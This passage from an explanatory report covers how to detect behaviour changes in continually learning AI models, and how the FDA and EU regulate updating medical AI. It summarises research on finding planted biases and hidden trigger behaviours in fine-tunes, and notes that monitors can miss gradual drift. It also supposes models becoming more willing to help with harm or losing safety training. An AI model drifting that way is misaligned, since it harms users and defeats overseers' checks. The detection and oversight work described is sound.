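These faults were all planted. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied side effects, which are closer to what a self-updating agent would produce, in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They collected 213 user-uploaded fine-tunes from the model library Hugging Face and measured whether each had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests. Their adapter then had to report whether the model was safer, riskier or about the same. The table gives its accuracy, with the accuracy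 of always choosing the most common answer in brackets.

| Fine-tuned models | Kinds of harm | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Seen in training | 72.6% (64.6%) | 60.6% (53.7%) |
| Seen in training | New | 66.9% (43.7%) | 61.2% (45.0%) |
| New | New | 56.3% (48.4%) | 51.9% (51.0%) |

A company that checks its own agent mostly faces the case in the first row, since every update is new but the company can train the adapter on the harms it worries about. The adapter has some skill in that case, but not enough for the company to rely on it to approve an update. The test set was also small, about a tenth of the fine-tunes.

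Other methods compare what two versions would write. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, run both on ordinary web text and compute, for each possible next token v after a text x,

Δ(v, x) = ℓ_new(v, x) − ℓ_old(v, x)

where ℓ is the score that the model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. They then count which tokens rise most often. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking gives "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. In models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to roughly a third of them. An earlier method that compares activations got worse when the training data included unrelated text, as an agent's experience usually would, and Diff Mining beat it at every mixture they tried. But a list of words is hard to interpret. If "cents" rose for the billing agent, an engineer still wouldn't know whether it had learned to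 charge in cents or to avoid them.

In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues compare two models' whole answers. Their software proposes descriptions of how the models differ and tests them statistically. It reliably recovered changes that the researchers had planted. Such comparisons can still miss the important difference. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a model had learned to assume that its user was a woman. Two methods failed to detect this, though they correctly detected that its answers had become shorter and less detailed. The same methods found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini.

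Behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger is even harder to detect, because an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger never sees the behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) looks for the trigger in the weights by ranking tokens by how strongly they match the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to respond to. The paper presents its score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

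The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that engineers will eventually monitor the internal mechanism behind a model's refusals. If 50 internal features produce refusals, software could check those 50 after every batch of updates and perhaps detect a change before it affects behaviour. The Initiative acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet. One difficulty is telling which features an update created. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a procedure that retrains the feature-finding tool in stages, changing the model and the data separately. The procedure attributes to fine-tuning only the features that appear when both are new. Repeating it every five hours would be a lot of work.

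For now, these methods are most useful for deciding what to test. If an adapter reports that an update made the billing agent more willing to help with fraud, the supplier can run a large set of fraud requests on both versions and measure the difference. A reassuring report shouldn't replace the usual tests. The adapters learned to describe fine-tunes of one fixed starting model, and an agent that has updated itself hundreds of times may differ too much from that model for them to describe it accurately.

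## How regulators treat systems that keep learning

A company that tests its own agent usually decides for itself whether the results are good enough, but a medical device manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before selling a new device, and often before changing one. Medical regulators have therefore had to work out how to handle software that keeps changing.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A manufacturer generally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under an alternative that Congress wrote into law in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can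 make the planned changes without applying again.

### What the manufacturer has to plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also covers how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether software will install the updates without human review, and whether all devices will get the same update or some will adapt to their own hospital or patients. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

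These are recommendations, so a manufacturer can propose another approach. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, departing from it can make the device illegal to sell. The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three parts.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. If the retrained model meets these conditions, the manufacturer can release it. If the new model can also predict an emergency before it begins, the manufacturer would have to apply again before offering this as a use of the device, because the plan included no tests of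 predictions. In another example, the manufacturer of ventilator software retrains its model as planned but has to measure the results against a different standard from the one in the protocol, which also requires a new application.

Every planned change must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA prefers a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The limits on updates therefore apply to what the device does, not to how much its weights change.

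### How the manufacturer tests an update

The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites. The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent version, which makes it easier to catch small losses in performance that add up over several updates.

The manufacturer also has to check performance that the update wasn't meant to change but might have affected. If an update fails a test, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had nothing to do with the plan.

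Manufacturers have used such plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original on patients outside the training data. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups. Fibresolve is a locked, or frozen, model, so the update was ordinary retraining, though it required less paperwork.

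The FDA leaves manufacturers to propose the numerical limits, such as how much decline in performance is acceptable. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns such limits into automatic decisions, and tests it on a model that predicts sepsis. One retrained version detected 70.2% of cases, which was above the fixed minimum of 66% but 2.1 points below the original model, so the software referred it for clinical review. The software approved the next version, although it detected only 69.7%.

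The software was better at noticing a change in patients. On real data from two hospitals, it raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital and flagged every batch of at least 500 patients from the other. But it can't detect a change in how patients' measurements relate to the disease, and its limits are only illustrative.

### Whether any authorised device updates itself

The FDA's guidance covers devices whose software installs updates without human involvement. The agency says it will consider plans for such updates, and suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates". In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA officials confirmed that the guidance also applies to generative AI and urged manufacturers to discuss automatic updates with the agency before applying.

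Apparently no authorised device works this way yet. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were locked, and in October 2026 Afdideh and colleagues still described them as "generally locked". "Generally" allows for exceptions, but public documents show little sign of any. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with such plans. None of their public summaries mentioned continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. A device that retrained itself would probably need both, although a manufacturer might leave them out of a public summary.

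Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Eglovitch (2026) summarises the study in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Use is growing, at least in radiology, where 22 of the 34 devices with plans received clearance in 2025. The FDA also has a category of imaging software that by definition comes with a plan, and it formally classified that category as moderate-risk in an order (FDA, 2026).

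### The European Union's rules

In the EU, a high-risk AI system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the law's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification", a term defined in Article 3(23). The Act exempts changes that the provider defined during the first assessment and recorded in its technical documentation.

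The exception resembles an FDA plan, but the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider has to give. The minimum could be anything from a statement that the provider will retrain the system on users' corrections to a specification of the data, tests and limits for every update.

Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has its own rules about changes. The two laws' concepts don't correspond directly, so a manufacturer must consider each update under both. Afdideh and colleagues say that no EU law yet provides a procedure equivalent to the FDA's, although EU bodies have begun to issue joint guidance.

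According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and documentation of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell static models. The reform would add change control plans to the device rules, but these would cover only changes that a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. Manufacturers of innovative systems often can't anticipate changes that early.

### A weekly update in a hospital

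If a hospital used the coding agent for its billing software, the FDA's device rules wouldn't apply, because US law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility. Suppose instead that the supplier adapts the agent to recommend settings for infusion pumps. Instead of its old mistake about cents, it might now confuse micrograms with milligrams and recommend a dose a thousand times too large. Nurses and pharmacists correct its recommendations, and every weekend the supplier trains it on that week's corrections.

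The supplier might find it harder to get the agent authorised than to get its updates into a plan. By June 2026, the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices but apparently none with generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

If the FDA did authorise the agent, a weekly update could fit a narrow plan. The supplier could propose to retrain it only to reduce dosing errors, using corrections for the same drugs, kinds of patient and inputs. The FDA's guidance allows for anything from yearly to continuous updates, so the weekly schedule wouldn't rule this out. Each weekend, the supplier would compare the new version with the original and with last week's, and discard it if it failed.

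The testing would take a lot of data. Suppose the original agent gets 95% of test cases right, and the supplier wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 93%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each test needs about 820 cases, or nearly 43,000 a year if every weekly test uses new ones. Reusing cases would reduce that number, but the developers could gradually learn what the test contains and tune later versions to it. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

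Some updates wouldn't fit the plan. If the supplier had applied only for adult patients, it couldn't use an update to extend the agent to children. A plan also couldn't cover an agent that absorbs whatever lessons it finds useful, because nobody could describe those changes in advance or choose tests for them.

Lessons kept as notes might still need authorisation. The FDA's criterion is whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and a note about units could change a dose without changing any weights. Notes would still have a practical advantage, because a pharmacist could read each one before the agent used it.

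In the EU, the supplier could also try to define the weekly update in its first conformity assessment. If the definition is too vague, each update might count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. No supplier could realistically do that every week, so it would probably sell a frozen agent and save the corrections for an occasional new version.

### Rules built around a finished model

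Outside medicine, regulators often focus on the model itself. In the Lawfare article *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that such rules could fail if models learn in use. Some provisions of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, a rough measure of ability. If a model gains abilities from its users, this measure and pre-release audits become less reliable. There could also be at least as many different models as users.

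Liability would also become harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate by race, and a software company adapts it for insurance. An insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate by how they use it. The insurance agent caused the change but may not know how to prevent it, and the developer, who has the expertise, no longer controls the model. Regulating developers as organisations instead of regulating their models would leave much of this problem unsolved.

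Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that rules based on a model's abilities at release work less well when improvements come from elsewhere, such as better tools, more computation per answer or access to restricted data. They list continual learning as a likely future problem, because malicious users could make a safe model unsafe, or the model could accidentally lose its safety training. They would keep model-based rules and add other forms of oversight. For instance, a company that makes a model much more capable by building a product around it would share responsibility for managing the risks. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, so they have a stake in how regulators divide that responsibility.

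They also discuss the objection that the base model is the best thing to regulate because a system's abilities still depend mostly on it. This objection is reasonable against their argument about tools, but it is weaker for continual learning, which changes the model itself.

Existing rules address part of the criticism. An FDA plan applies to a device with a stated use, however much computing power went into its model, and it can cover versions that adapt to individual hospitals. The FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor safety and performance as they release updates. For general-purpose models, Goemans and colleagues note that the code of practice under the EU AI Act requires monitoring after release. They think monitoring could reduce the risks of continual learning, but that much depends on how developers implement the learning.

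Monitoring can miss gradual changes in a system. Goemans and colleagues suggest, among other things, that developers watch public benchmarks and online forums for new ways to make models more capable. This could reveal a widely shared technique, but not a gradual change in one hospital's agent. According to Afdideh and colleagues, the FDA's database of adverse events also misses slow declines in accuracy, because they don't count as reportable events. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices after deployment, though some think its current powers are adequate.

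If every user's agent learns separately, regulators may want to examine each one. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuously monitoring individual models could raise real privacy concerns. For example, an agent that has absorbed a hospital's corrections may also have absorbed information about patients.
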